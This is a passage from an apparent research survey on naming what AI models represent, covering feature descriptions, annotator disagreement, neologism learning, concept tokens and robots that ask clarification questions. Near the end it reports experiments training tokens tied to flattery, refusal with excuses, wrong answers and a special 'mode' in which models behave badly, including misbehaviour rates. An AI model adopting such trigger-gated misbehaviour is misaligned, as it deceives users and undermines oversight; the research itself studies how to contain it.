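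Choosing the best of five descriptions also raises the score, even if all five are useless. Five useless descriptions might score .35, .45, .50, .60 and .70, so their average is .52 but the best score is .70. Two randomised checks on GPT-2 XL measure the size of this effect.

| | Best of five | Average of five |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | .85 | .65 |
| Random texts in random clusters | .68 | .54 |
| Descriptions taken from other features | .65 | .52 |

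The best of five descriptions written for other features scored .65, about the same as GPT-Explain's single description of the right feature. PRISM's .85 should therefore be compared with .65 to .68 rather than .5. It is still well above that range, and PRISM's average score is also higher than the averages for random descriptions, so its descriptions do carry information about their features.

The scores also depend heavily on which model writes the test texts. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote both the descriptions and the original tests. When other models wrote the tests, PRISM's best score on GPT-2 XL fell from .85 to between .58 and .71. PRISM still scored higher than GPT-Explain each time, so the ranking of the two methods is more reliable than their exact scores.

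Seven people described the clusters of eight features and rated how similar their own descriptions were, to test whether people would divide the features the way PRISM does. Their ratings mostly agreed with PRISM's, which is encouraging, but the test covered very few features.

### Choosing how many

Because k is fixed at five, a feature that represents one concept still gets five descriptions, and a feature that represents eight has some of them merged. The similarity score shows when descriptions are redundant. For one SAE feature in Gemma, all five were about time, so one would have been enough. The output doesn't show when concepts have been merged, and Kopf and colleagues acknowledge that five clusters may miss important concepts.

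Increasing k from one cluster to ten raised the best score from .75 to .88 but lowered the average from .75 to .61. More descriptions make it more likely that one is very good, but a typical description gets worse as the method splits coherent patterns into fragments. With one cluster, PRISM's single description scored .75, compared with .64 for GPT-Explain, so about half of PRISM's advantage seems to come from how it samples and describes texts rather than from having five descriptions.

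Other methods let the number of concepts per neuron vary. In *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes one broad explanation of a neuron and breaks it into single conditions, which the method clusters into concepts. This gave about five concepts per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B and 2.2 to 2.5 in two smaller models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. The method then rewrites each description several times, checking every version against the neuron's real activity. The rewriting raised the correlation between predicted and real activity by about .05 to .10. The main comparison is with the same method without the rewriting, so it shows that feedback improves descriptions but not that several descriptions are better than one.

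The count also depends on what a method asks for. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CoE*, had a language model describe the image patches that activate each channel (a group of related units) of an image network. After removing duplicates, they gave each remaining description a weight p equal to its share of all the descriptions, which makes this a true table of weighted links. To measure how mixed a channel is, they used a normalised entropy. Leaving aside an adjustment for short lists, with P descriptions it is

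H = −Σ p log p / log P

The normalized entropy of the weights is 0 when one description has all the weight and 1 when all descriptions have equal weight. For three descriptions, weights of .90, .05 and .05 give .36, and weights of .50, .25 and .25 give .95.

Yu and colleagues report an average of 13 descriptions per channel in one network. But they told the language model to consider 13 kinds of property, including colour, shape, texture and scene. A channel that responds only to red balls could easily collect "red", "round" and "ball", three properties of one concept. The average is therefore weak evidence about how many unrelated concepts a channel mixes, which researchers already disagree about.

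Their method does use the links to explain decisions about particular photographs. A language model reads a caption of the photograph and picks the description that fits it best, much as the word "nest" shows that the bird is meant.

Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, use a threshold to decide how many labels to give each neuron, instead of fixing the number. Their method proposes several labels for a neuron in an image network, generates pictures for each label and ranks the labels by how strongly the pictures activate the neuron. It keeps the top labels but drops any that are too similar to a higher-ranked one. When allowed only one label, the method tended to give neurons that respond to several concepts a generic one, such as "patterned items". When allowed several, it labelled one neuron with polka dots, metal textures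 and black-and-white colouring. Bai and colleagues give examples of these longer lists but report no scores for them.

Fit alone can't settle the number, because it always favours more links. Thomason and Mooney used two measures that pull in opposite directions. Homogeneity, h, is highest when every item has a synset to itself, and completeness, c, is highest when all items share one. They combined them as

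V = 2hc / (h + c)

An extreme split with h = 1 and c = .3 scores .46, while a moderate one with both at .7 scores .70. Calculating h and c requires a correct answer to compare with, which ImageNet supplied. A newly found feature has no such answer, so someone has to decide how much detail is useful.

Each extra link also leaves the reader less sure which pattern an active feature indicates. If a feature has five equally weighted descriptions, knowing that it was active leaves log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits of uncertainty about which pattern was in the text. In the extreme case, a table with a separate link for every example would fit all the examples already seen but predict nothing about the next one.

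### Labels kept apart by group

Vera also gave several learners different example photographs for the same invented words. Without communicating, the learners all agreed on 93% of new photographs, mostly because they shared DINOv2's embeddings. People don't have this shared basis, and the usual method of combining their labels hides differences in experience. Suppose ten people label the bride in red. Of the seven who don't know the custom, six choose "festival" and one chooses "wedding". All three who know it choose "wedding". A majority vote records "festival", six to four. Separate records for each group would show that everyone who knew the custom recognised the wedding.

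Merging labels can also favor vague ones. Bai and colleagues tested automatic descriptions of neurons against a collection in which three people had described each neuron. They used 103 neurons for which at least two of the three descriptions were similar. Labeling every neuron "depictions" still scored higher overall than any of the three methods they compared, on all three measures of similarity. When people describe a neuron differently, the label most similar to all their descriptions may be too vague for any of them to find useful.

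The best-known trials of keeping each annotator's labels separate concern offensive text, where people often disagree. In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2022) trained a network with shared layers and a separate output for each annotator on seven tasks involving hate speech and emotions. A majority vote over these outputs predicted the majority label as well as or better than a network trained on that label alone. The spread of the outputs also tracked real disagreement between annotators better than standard measures of model uncertainty did.

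*Jury Learning* (Gordon and colleagues, 2022) extends the modelling of individual annotators to groups. The system predicts how each annotator would judge a comment, and the user chooses a "jury" by specifying which groups it should contain and in what proportions. When practitioners chose their own juries, 14% of the system's classifications changed. The choice of labellers therefore matters in practice, but we can't tell whether the new classifications were better, because there is no neutral standard to judge them by. The size of the effect may also differ for names of objects, because whether a comment is offensive depends more on values than whether a photograph shows a wedding.

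Keeping separate records for each group requires more raters. If half of a large group would choose a label, the standard error in estimating that share is about 16 percentage points with a sample of ten people and about 22 with a sample of five. Majority votes most often override small groups, whose estimates are also the least certain.

Someone must also choose the groups. Marti and colleagues grouped people by their answers about penguins and politicians, and found that people from the same country often held different versions of a concept. Grouping the same people by nationality would have averaged over those versions. A table with a separate entry for every person would avoid this problem, but predicting what a new person would call something would still require assuming that they resemble people already in the table.

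### Where a list of words stops helping

Linking one word to several concepts works best when each concept already has a good name. "Crane" needs two links, one to the bird and one to the machine, and English can describe both. For an unnamed concept, adding more existing words usually adds alternatives. If a feature is linked to "legal clauses" and "medical scans", the links mean that it responds to one or the other. But BERT's cluster of German footballers' first names at the start of a sentence requires several conditions to hold at once. Four separate links to "German", "footballer", "first name" and "start of a sentence" would include every German noun and every sentence opening.

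A scheme could allow combined conditions, as the annotators of BERT did, but this produces a description rather than a short name, and it works only if people can state the conditions. Kopf and colleagues accept that PRISM can't capture patterns that are hard to express in words, such as the steps of an algorithm. The chess researchers had no conditions to combine for the AlphaZero concept they struggled to describe. They could have linked it to "bishop moves", "pawn advances" and "queen sacrifices", but each label, though true of some position, would also have fit thousands of ordinary games.

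## Trials of new words for concepts

When no existing word picks out a concept, people can coin a new word, as English speakers did with "doomscrolling". In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt and colleagues propose coining words for human and machine concepts. Several groups have since trained new words into language models. Using these words often works well for controlling the models, but what people learn from the words is less clear.

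### The case for coining words

The argument assumes that people and machines divide the world differently. On this view, some concepts belong only to people, some belong only to machines, and even those that look shared differ on close inspection. One example is move 37 of the second game in the 2016 match between AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo's move surprised expert players, and the program went on to win. Some pattern on the board may have prompted the move, but people don't yet understand what it was.

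If the premise is right, understanding and controlling a machine are both communication problems, and people and machines need words for each other's concepts. People can teach a machine a word for one of their own concepts, such as what they mean by a varied set of answers. They can also attach a word to something the machine does, then use it to find out what the word covers.

Hewitt and colleagues want words instead of long explanations because successful words have a useful level of detail. People would rarely reuse a word for the exact position of the chairs around one table, while "thing" applies to so much that it conveys little. Words can also be combined to make new ones, as "house" is in "houseboat" and "courthouse".

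A new word can also help people avoid assuming too much about a concept. In 2017 OpenAI described a "sentiment neuron", whose activity tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative. The familiar label suggests that the neuron detects what people mean by sentiment. An invented name would remind researchers that the neuron might respond to something else, as the "wolf" classifier responded to snow.

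### Three reasons to do without them

One rival view is that scale will close the gap between human and machine concepts. Language models could barely write a coherent paragraph a few years ago and now write good code and poetry, so they have evidently learned many human concepts without anyone coining words for them. Evidence that models' representations converge as they grow gives this view some support, though the representations agree only coarsely. Hewitt and colleagues reply that the gap will widen once machines outperform people, because people don't yet know how to do what those machines do. This is plausible but not certain, since a stronger chess player may only be calculating more moves ahead with familiar ideas.

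Others think that existing words are enough. Most technical terms are introduced with definitions in older words, so anyone willing to repeat the definition could manage without the term. And if nobody can describe a concept, it is hard to see how anyone could claim to understand it. Hewitt and colleagues accept that a description may exist for every concept, but they point out that it would be tedious to describe a house each time instead of saying "house". That is a good argument for shorthand, but it doesn't support their title's stronger claim that people *can't* understand AI with the words they have. Concepts that people can learn from examples but can't describe are a harder case for the view that existing words are enough. Grandmasters may have learned such concepts by studying AlphaZero's moves.

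A third group would rather have a full map of the network. If researchers knew what every feature and circuit does, they could trace any answer to its causes and check any explanation against the map. A coined word doesn't allow this check, because it changes the model's input and leaves the processing as opaque as before. Hewitt and colleagues reply that mapping won't scale to ever larger models, and that biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* without gaining a meaningful understanding of it. The map would also need labels, and the naming problem would remain if 101 entries were all labelled "plural nouns".

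### How a model learns a word

Neologism learning takes a finished language model and adds one word to it, in four steps:

1. Add a new token to the vocabulary and give it the embedding of some unrelated word as a starting point.
2. Collect questions. For each one, obtain a preferred answer that shows the concept and a rejected answer that doesn't.
3. Add an ordinary request containing the new word to each question, such as "Give me a ___ answer."
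4. Adjust the word's embedding to make the preferred answers more likely than the rejected ones. Leave the rest of the model fixed.

The model therefore behaves exactly as before whenever the new word is absent.

In symbols, training looks for the embedding that minimises the average of a loss L over all the examples. Let x be a question with its request, y⁺ the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one. For any answer y, let

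r(y) = log [p(y | x) / p₀(y | x)]

where p is the probability that the model gives the answer with the current embedding, and p₀ is the probability before training. So r(y) is positive if training has made the answer more likely. The loss is

L = −log σ(β[r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)]) − log σ(β r(y⁺))

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how quickly further improvement stops counting. The first term shrinks as the preferred answer gains on the rejected one, and the second shrinks only if the preferred answer itself becomes more likely. (Written out in full, the first term subtracts the original model's preference from the current one. Both papers by Hewitt's group print a plus sign there, apparently a misprint.)

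The table shows the loss for three invented cases, with β at .2.

| | r(y⁺) | r(y⁻) | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | .69 | .69 | 1.39 |
| Preferred answer more likely, rejected answer less likely | 5 | −5 | .13 | .31 | .44 |
| Both less likely, the rejected answer more so | −5 | −15 | .13 | 1.31 | 1.44 |

With only the first term, the last two cases would look equally good. In early experiments without the second term, both kinds of answer became less likely, and the model's text degenerated.

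Image researchers had used a similar method earlier. In textual inversion, which Rinon Gal and colleagues introduced in 2022, a user supplies a few pictures of an object, and training finds an embedding for a new word that makes an otherwise unchanged image generator draw the object. The user can then put the word into other prompts, for example to ask for a painting of the object. Language researchers had also trained embeddings for unchanged models, in a method called soft prompting, but they placed the embeddings in front of every input. With neologism learning, the user chooses when to use the new word and where to put it in a sentence.

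Hewitt and colleagues first tried their method on a small model, Gemma 2B. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always picked 5 or 7, so 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a randomly chosen number. Random guessing would reach 99% after 40 guesses. The researchers trained a word for diversity on general questions, preferring answers that differed from earlier ones. The word also made Gemma's number guesses much more varied, even though the guessing task was quite unlike its training.

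### Seven words for Gemma

In October 2025, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues published a larger trial, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, which trained words for seven concepts in Gemma-3-4B, another small model. For each concept, a stronger model produced the preferred answers by answering 700 questions three times under an English instruction, such as "Be as concise as possible." Gemma's prompts contained the new word instead of the instruction.

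The researchers then used each word with 100 new questions and measured how much of the gap it closed:

(score with the word − usual score) / (score of the training answers − usual score)

For example, Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training answers for the single-sentence concept averaged 1.2. A word that brought the average down to about 22 would close half the gap.

| What the answers should do | New word | Long description | First synonym | Best synonym |
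|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be long | 36% | 39% | −1% | 24% |
| Be short | 105% | 110% | 36% | 58% |
| Use one sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% | 86% |
| Use the word "like" often | 103% | 32% | 2% | 5% |
| Flatter the user | 103% | 100% | 17% | 33% |
| Refuse, with an excuse | 95% | 76% | 23% | 44% |
| Be wrong | 103% | 127% | 13% | 24% |
| **Average** | **92%** | **83%** | **25%** | **39%** |

A figure above 100% means that the answers went further than the training answers. Six of the seven new words closed nearly all of the gap or more, but the seventh, for long answers, did badly. Training with a simpler loss, which only made the preferred answers more likely, closed 70% of the gap on average. The words also worked for four of five more specific concepts, such as references to islands. For the fifth, references to payments, the answers followed the instructions less well than the training answers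 had.

### Asking the model what its word means

The other columns of the table come from self-verbalization, in which researchers ask the model to explain its new word, for example by giving synonyms or describing the answers that the word produces. The model has seen the word only in requests, never with a definition, so it might make up an explanation.

Plug-in evaluation tests whether the model's explanation of a new word is right. The researchers replace the word in the request with the explanation and measure the same score. A correct explanation should have much the same effect as the word.

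In an informal test of the single-sentence word, the researchers asked Gemma for ten synonyms. Its output incorrectly defined the word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without" and listed "no", "lack" and "absence" among the synonyms. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average length of Gemma's answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65% of the way to the one-sentence target. The same request cut the median answer of Gemini-2.5-Flash, a stronger model, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, meaning a word that people see as unrelated but that has a similar effect on models.

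The researchers called "lack" "machine-only" based on their own judgement of how people would read it. A person asked for "a lack answer" might also guess that something should be missing and keep the answer short. It would help to know how random nouns in the same position affect answer length. The effects of some of Gemma's other suggestions varied widely. "Text" brought the average down to 17.7 sentences, while "record" hardly changed it.

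Many of Gemma's synonyms also seem to describe the word that training started from rather than the concept learned. The new word for frequent use of "like" began with the embedding of "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". The word for short answers began as "accurate", and its synonyms were "exact", "precise" and "accurate". The word for long answers also began as "accurate", but Gemma gave "extensive" and "lengthy" as synonyms. Those seem like good synonyms to a human reader, yet asking for "a lengthy answer" closed only 13% of the gap.

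*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) found something similar in a model that takes both images and text. When asked directly about learned tokens, the model usually related them to the blank space where their training had started.

### What the 83% says about existing words

To get the long descriptions, Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma twelve questions about each word. Gemini-2.5-Flash compared the replies with Gemma's replies to nearly the same questions without the word, and summed them up as one instruction. The instructions closed 83% of the gap on average.

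That measures more than how well Gemma explains itself. The questions also contained the request "Give me a ___ answer", so the replies could show the behaviour as well as describe it, and Gemini could report the behaviour shown. The researchers suspect that this happened with the word for "like", because Gemma kept using "like" in its replies. In *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It*, the useful text also came from the model's behaviour. With the learned tokens in place, the model described objects in finer detail, and a prompt summarising those descriptions scored 12.5, compared with 14.7 for the tokens themselves. Gemma did explain some words directly, though, such as when it said that its wrong answers showed "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt", which is roughly right.

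A description can also score well but mislead its reader. The training answers for the "wrong" concept were supposed to be factually wrong or fatally flawed, but the description told Gemma to give random words, strings of characters and broken sentences. It closed 127% of the gap because gibberish is not a correct answer. However, a reader of the description would not expect a fluent answer with a false date.

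The result gives some support to the rival view that existing words are enough, since English descriptions could do nearly everything that these new words did. Most of the difference between 83% and 92% comes from the word for "like". Across the other six concepts, the descriptions averaged 92% and the new words 90%.

But this was almost guaranteed, because all seven concepts began as English instructions. The trial shows that a new word can stand for a concept that English already expresses, but not whether models have concepts that English doesn't express, which matters most for the argument.

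The 25% for first synonyms covers only the words that Gemma generated, so it doesn't show that no single English word would do. For short answers, Gemma never generated "brief" or "concise". The new words do have the advantage of being shorter than the descriptions, which each took a paragraph.

Stronger models may not need training to learn a new word. For each of five concepts, the researchers put ten examples of the new word's use in the prompt. Gemma closed 46% of the gap, compared with 101% with trained words, but Gemini-2.5-Flash closed 96% and Gemini-2.5-Pro closed 86%.

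There is also some evidence that a familiar word can help a model more than a definition does. In *Skill Neologisms*, Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026) gave open models three worked examples of XOR, a logical operation that outputs 1 when two bits differ. Adding the name "XOR" raised accuracy substantially more than adding a description. For the opposite operation, XNOR, neither the name nor a description helped. "XOR" is about 15 times as common as "XNOR" in recent text, so the models have probably had more chance to associate it with a procedure.

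### Using several words at once

If a new word becomes part of the language, it should combine with other words. Hewitt and colleagues trained three words together: "short" for shorter answers, "numerical" for answers with more numbers, and "likely" for answers more probable under a Gemini model than a reference answer. Of the three concepts, "likely" is the closest to one without a name. People can define it in a sentence, but they would struggle to write such an answer on request.

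The table compares the new words with a prompt that contained five examples. The score for a combination is the harmonic mean of the success rates, which is low if any of them is low.

| Request | Five examples | New words |
|---|---|---|
| Short | .92 | .74 |
| Numerical | .98 | .97 |
| Likely | .28 | .67 |
| Short and numerical | .57 | .55 |
| Short and likely | .70 | .70 |
| Numerical and likely | .20 | .37 |
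| All three | .39 | .48 |

The new words did better than the examples in the prompt only when the request included "likely". The comparison isn't quite even, because training used hundreds of examples and the prompt contained five. Gemma also seems to have learned "likely" partly as "short". When asked for a likely answer, it gave a short one 63% of the time. Shortness can't be all it learned, since only 4% of its answers were short when the request combined "numerical" and "likely".

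Other tests show how much a word's effect depends on the sentence in which the model learned it. Five words trained only with "Give me a ___ answer" closed 101% of the gap in that sentence, but 75% in reworded requests and 52% in requests that used two of the words. Longer training on 16 phrasings, some with "not", raised the results to 96% for reworded requests and 76% for requests with two of the words.

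Berthon and colleagues trained words for skills such as transforming a string of digits. Every training example required the target skill, but the other skills varied so that the word wouldn't become tied to one combination. Words trained separately could work together without further training, both on digit problems and on Skill-Mix, a test that asks models to combine language skills.

### Learning from definitions

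In *Concept Tokens*, Sastre and Rosá (2026) tested whether a new token's embedding can be learned from definitions of a concept instead of from examples. They took texts that define a concept, replaced every mention of it with the new token, and trained only that token's embedding so that Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, would better predict the texts. This method needs no preferred or rejected answers.

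One token stood for "hallucinations", the fluent but false statements that language models sometimes make. Without special instructions, the model gave false answers to 28.7% of 1,000 general-knowledge questions. The share fell to 21.9% when the model was instructed not to generate the token's concept, and rose to 31.2% when it was instructed to generate it. But the English word "hallucinations" lowered the share further than the token did, to 19.1%. Both reductions came mostly from the model declining to answer more often, so it also gave fewer correct answers.

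The token was more useful for "recasting", in which a language teacher repeats a learner's sentence in corrected form without pointing out the mistake. The model replied to 306 answers by Uruguayan schoolchildren learning English, 215 of which contained mistakes. It was also supposed to ask a follow-up question each time.

| What the instructions contained | Recast an answer with mistakes | "Corrected" an answer without mistakes | Asked a follow-up question |
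|---|---|---|---|
| The word "recasting" | 17% | 70% | – |
| The new token | 62% | 54% | 98% |
| The word and its full definitions | 94% | 90% | 63% |

With only the English word, the model mostly pointed out mistakes openly. With full definitions, it recast nearly everything, including correct sentences, and often left out the follow-up question. The new token was a useful compromise, though the model still "corrected" more than half of the correct answers.

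Sastre and Rosá also trained one token on the Wikipedia article about the Eiffel Tower and another on a 35-page article about the "Austral Tower", an invented landmark in Montevideo. With the Eiffel Tower token, the model correctly answered questions about the architect and location, wrote accurate summaries and made a joke about the tower. With the Austral Tower token, it identified the subject as a famous tower associated with Montevideo, but made up names, dates and heights that contradicted the article. Buenos Aires and Montevideo were competing completions for a sentence about the tower's location. The test had only ten prompts per tower and no scores, so the results are suggestive at best.

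A single embedding is large enough to hold detailed information. Sastre and Rosá cite earlier experiments in which one embedding made an unchanged model reproduce a long text word for word. But when an embedding has to fit many passages at once, it seems to keep their general theme and lose the details. This was enough for the Eiffel Tower because the model already had the details and the token only had to retrieve them.

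If this holds more widely, neologism learning should work better for concepts a model has already formed than for human concepts it lacks. New words would then be more useful for referring to machine concepts than for teaching machines something entirely new.

### Fine-tuning and plain instructions

The usual way to change a model's behaviour is fine-tuning, which continues the training of the model itself. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025) compares fine-tuning with neologism learning on Mistral 7B, an open model. The new word "~short" stood for answers under 50 words, and "~kidmode" for answers suited to young schoolchildren. The fine-tuning used LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of extra weights. Each new word had 4,096 trainable numbers, compared with about 3.4 million for LoRA.

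| Method | Gap closed, short answers | Gap closed, answers for children |
|---|---|---|
| English instruction | 94.8% | 85.7% |
| New word | 95.5% | 69.2% |
| Fine-tuning | −16.5% | 60.3% |
| Both new words together | 84.5% | 23.4% |

The fine-tuned model got the negative score because it sometimes repeated itself until it hit the length limit. Measured by its median answer, it closed 86.9% of the gap. Park and colleagues gave both methods the same settings and didn't look for the best ones for fine-tuning, so the result doesn't show that new words are better in general. Training the new words took about 50 minutes per pass through the data, compared with 80 for fine-tuning.

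The more important comparison is with the English instruction, which tied with the new word on short answers and clearly beat it on answers for children. When the request used both new words, "~kidmode" had little effect, although a short answer for a child is easy to ask for in English.

The model's synonyms were better than most of Gemma's. For "~kidmode" it gave "childlike", "innocent", "uncomplicated" and "simple", although training had started from the word "general". For "~short" it gave "brief" and "succinct", but also "momentary" and "fleeting", which describe time rather than length of text. The model may therefore have placed "~short" close to the English "short" and given it some of that word's other meanings.

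### Words that a model can recognise and produce

In most of these trials, people could use the new word, but Hewitt and colleagues prevented the model from writing it. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, let the model write it too, because they needed words to label unwanted behaviour during training. Alongside the embedding, they trained a second list of numbers that determines when the model produces the word. They also added new kinds of training question, in which the model had to judge whether a text contained the concept, pick which of two texts contained more of it, or name what it saw.

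In pilot tests on two small Qwen models, words trained only through requests like "Give me a ___ answer" failed in 11 of 12 configurations, because learning to follow these requests did not reliably teach the model to recognise the concept in a text or compare two texts. With the new questions, 17 of 18 runs passed.

The researchers then trained words for several kinds of behaviour in three models with 27 to 32 billion parameters. For every kind except harassment, the models answered the recognition and comparison questions correctly at least 93% of the time. They were worse at producing the right word, with accuracy from 40% to 100%.

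The models' explanations were even worse. Africa and Holmes asked each model 90 times for a one-word English synonym for the new word for dangerous sports advice. Qwen's most common reply was "imbalance", though it sometimes said "risky" or "careless". Gemma mostly said "understand" or "lied". OLMo said "entity" and "object", which are close to "thing", the word training had started from. All three models had learned to use the new word to tell dangerous advice from safe advice, but only Qwen could explain it even partly.

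Another sign of how well a model has learned a new word is whether it uses the word grammatically. In *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, Studdiford and Misra (2026) used captioned pictures to teach two Qwen models a pair of invented nouns. One noun went with pictures of a single imaginary creature and the other with pictures of several. The captions were identical except for the noun, and the models had no access to its spelling, so only the pictures showed which noun was plural. In new sentences without pictures, both models chose the matching verb form ("jumps" or "jump") more often than chance, though less often than with real nouns. The embeddings of the new nouns had also moved towards those of real singular or plural nouns. A model can therefore apply some of the grammar it has already learned to a new word, after as few as 15 examples per noun.

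Training the whole model on a word doesn't necessarily make the word more useful. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), O'Brien, Young and colleagues trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents describing a new token as marking a special mode in which AI systems may behave badly. They then trained it on examples of risky advice with the token in the instructions, hoping that the bad behaviour would stay tied to the token. On similar questions without the token, the model misbehaved 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that hadn't been trained on the documents. But describing the bad behaviour in a plain English prompt during training worked even better on those questions, and the token's benefit didn't carry over reliably to a smaller or a larger model.

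### What a new word tells people

A trained word has an embedding, which the model uses but which means nothing to a human reader, and a spelling, which is all that people see. The spelling gets its meaning from whoever picks the training answers. People know what "~kidmode" means because Park and colleagues chose answers written for children. If the training answers came from a machine concept that nobody understood, the word would steer the model just as well, but people couldn't tell what it meant from its spelling.

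In one experiment in the position paper by Hewitt and colleagues, the researchers had Gemma 2B score its own answers from 1 to 5. They then trained a word for "good" in Gemma's sense, using the highest-scoring answers as preferred and the lowest-scoring as rejected. Asking for "extremely good" answers in this sense produced an average score of 3.8, and asking for "extremely not good" ones produced 3.2, although training had never included "not". So the word captured something about how Gemma rates answers, but the researchers had to read the answers to find out what. They noticed that a "good" recipe for tiramisu used rich, effusive language and that a "not good" answer refused to give the recipe.

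The word helped here because it let the researchers ask for as many examples to learn from as they liked, including opposites. To test whether people understand a trained word, researchers could show them answers written with and without it, then ask them to sort new ones. The test would also need a comparison group that studied unrelated answers. Plug-in evaluation can't replace such a test, because it measures only how an explanation affects a model, and "lack" did well by that measure.

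## Trials of clarification questions

A table of weighted links gives a system the possible meanings of "crane", and the rest of the sentence often shows which one fits. When it doesn't, the system can ask the user. Each question takes some of the user's time, so the system has to decide whether to ask and what to ask.

### How much a question is worth

Suppose a photo library links "crane" to four clusters: construction machines with a probability of .5, wading birds with .25, folded paper birds with .125, and the cranes that carry film cameras with .125. The system's uncertainty about which cluster a person means is the entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, which here comes to .5 × 1 + .25 × 2 + .125 × 3 + .125 × 3 = 1.75 bits. The expected information gain of a question is the amount by which its answer should reduce this figure on average:

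gain = H − Σ P(a) H(a)

P(a) is the probability of answer a, and H(a) is the entropy that remains after it. If the system asks "Do you mean the machines?", the answer is "yes" half the time, which leaves no uncertainty. A "no" leaves three clusters with probabilities of .5, .25 and .25, or 1.5 bits. The average remaining entropy is .75 bits, so the question gains 1 bit. "Do you mean the paper birds?" gains only about .54 bits, because the answer is "no" seven times out of eight, and a "no" still leaves 1.38 bits.

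Information gain can rank questions, but it can't show whether any of them is worth asking. For that, the system needs to know how much better it would act with the answer and how much the question costs. The value-of-information rule is to ask only if

value of acting after the answer − cost of asking > value of acting now

Suppose a right guess is worth 1 and a wrong guess 0. Without asking, the system would choose the machines and be right half the time.

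| Question | Information gain | Chance of a right guess afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | .50 |
| "Do you mean the machines?" | 1 bit | .75 |
| "Do you mean the wading birds?" | .81 bits | .75 |
| "Do you mean the paper birds?" | .54 bits | .625 |
| "Which of these four do you mean?" | 1.75 bits | 1.00 |

The questions about machines and wading birds gain different amounts of information but are worth the same, .25, if the system has to act after one answer. Either is worth asking only if the burden of asking it is less than .25. The last question is worth the most but also takes the longest to read. If the system can keep asking until it is sure, starting with the machines is better because it then needs 1.75 questions on average, compared with 2 if it starts with the wading birds. Information gain and value differ even more when several meanings lead to the same action. If construction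 cranes and camera cranes go in the same folder, telling them apart gains information but doesn't change what the system does.

### Robots that ask what a word means

Thomason, Padmakumar and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Grounded Natural Language Understanding through Human-Robot Dialog*, ran the most direct trial of asking people about words. Before the trial, a robot had explored 32 objects by looking at each one, then grasping, lifting, lowering, dropping, pressing and pushing it, while recording pictures, sounds and forces. This gave the robot plenty of data about the objects, but it had no examples of which words applied to them.

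For each descriptive word, the system trained a classifier for each combination of action and sense, and gave more weight to the more accurate ones. "Yellow" came to depend mostly on looking at an object, and "rattling" on the sound it made when dropped.

When a command contained an unknown word, the system asked whether the word referred to a property of things. If so, it took the known words with the most similar embeddings and asked about them in turn. If the person said yes to one, the system linked the new word to that word's concept, as it did with "tall" and "long". If no known word matched, as with "red", the system created a new concept and asked the person to point out nearby objects that the word did and didn't describe. It also asked about the command until the person had confirmed every part, such as which object to fetch and where to take it.

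The researchers trained a virtual version of the robot in three rounds, each with 150 online workers, and it learned 25 new concepts. They then gave new tasks to other groups of workers. One group used the untrained system, another used a version that had learned only the concepts, and a third used a version that had also learned from the conversations how to interpret the grammar of commands. Workers rated from 1 to 7 whether they would use such a robot.

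| | Untrained | Concepts only | Concepts and grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions asked: go to a room | 3.0 | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Questions asked: deliver an object | 6.8 | 8.2 | 7.5 |
| Questions asked: move an object between rooms | 22.3 | 23.5 | 19.6 |
| Rating: go to a room | 3.1 | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| Rating: deliver an object | 3.2 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| Rating: move an object between rooms | 3.4 | 3.6 | 3.9 |

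None of the differences in the number of questions was statistically significant. The ratings rose significantly on all three tasks, but only for the version that had learned both concepts and grammar, and its averages were still below the midpoint of 4. The version that had learned only concepts is the better test of word learning, but its ratings were not significantly higher than the untrained system's, and it asked slightly more questions. Thomason and colleagues suggest that its larger vocabulary created new ambiguities, because "can" could now refer to a container as well as begin the phrase "can you".

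The question counts cover only conversations that arrived at the right task. On average, only 42% of workers succeeded in sending the robot to a room, 39% in having it deliver an object, and 9.5% in having it move one. There is also little evidence that the new concepts were correct. The researchers report that the system ranked unfamiliar objects sensibly by how well the word "can" fitted them, but they give no accuracy figures for the concepts.

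They also gave a demonstration with a physical robot. An experimenter asked it to fetch a rattling container from another room. The robot asked whether "rattling" meant the same as "empty", and the experimenter said no, then showed it a pill jar and a tub of beans that rattled, and a water bottle that didn't. The robot went to the other room and picked up a container that rattled. This is a single case with a cooperative researcher, but the robot did link the word to a concept based on sound, which it could not have learned from labelled photographs.

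*Learning how to learn* (Yu, Eshghi and Lemon, 2017) describes a system that learned words for colours and shapes from a simulated tutor, built from 177 conversations between people. The tutor's effort was scored as 5 points for supplying a word, 5 for correcting a false statement the system had made with confidence, and half a point for answering "yes" or "no". This scoring favoured asking "Is this red?" when the system was fairly sure, and saying that it didn't know when it wasn't. The system also learned how confident it had to be before it stopped asking, somewhere between 65% and 95%. It balanced accuracy against the tutor's effort better than hand-written rules did.

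Which object the system asks about also matters. *Sampling Approach Matters* (Pillai, Ferraro and colleagues, 2020) compared ways of choosing objects for people to describe, using stored descriptions instead of live conversations. Choosing objects typical of a visual group worked better than choosing at random, raising a summary score (maximum 1) from .75 to .82 for colour words, from .19 to .25 for shapes and from .49 to .62 for names of objects.

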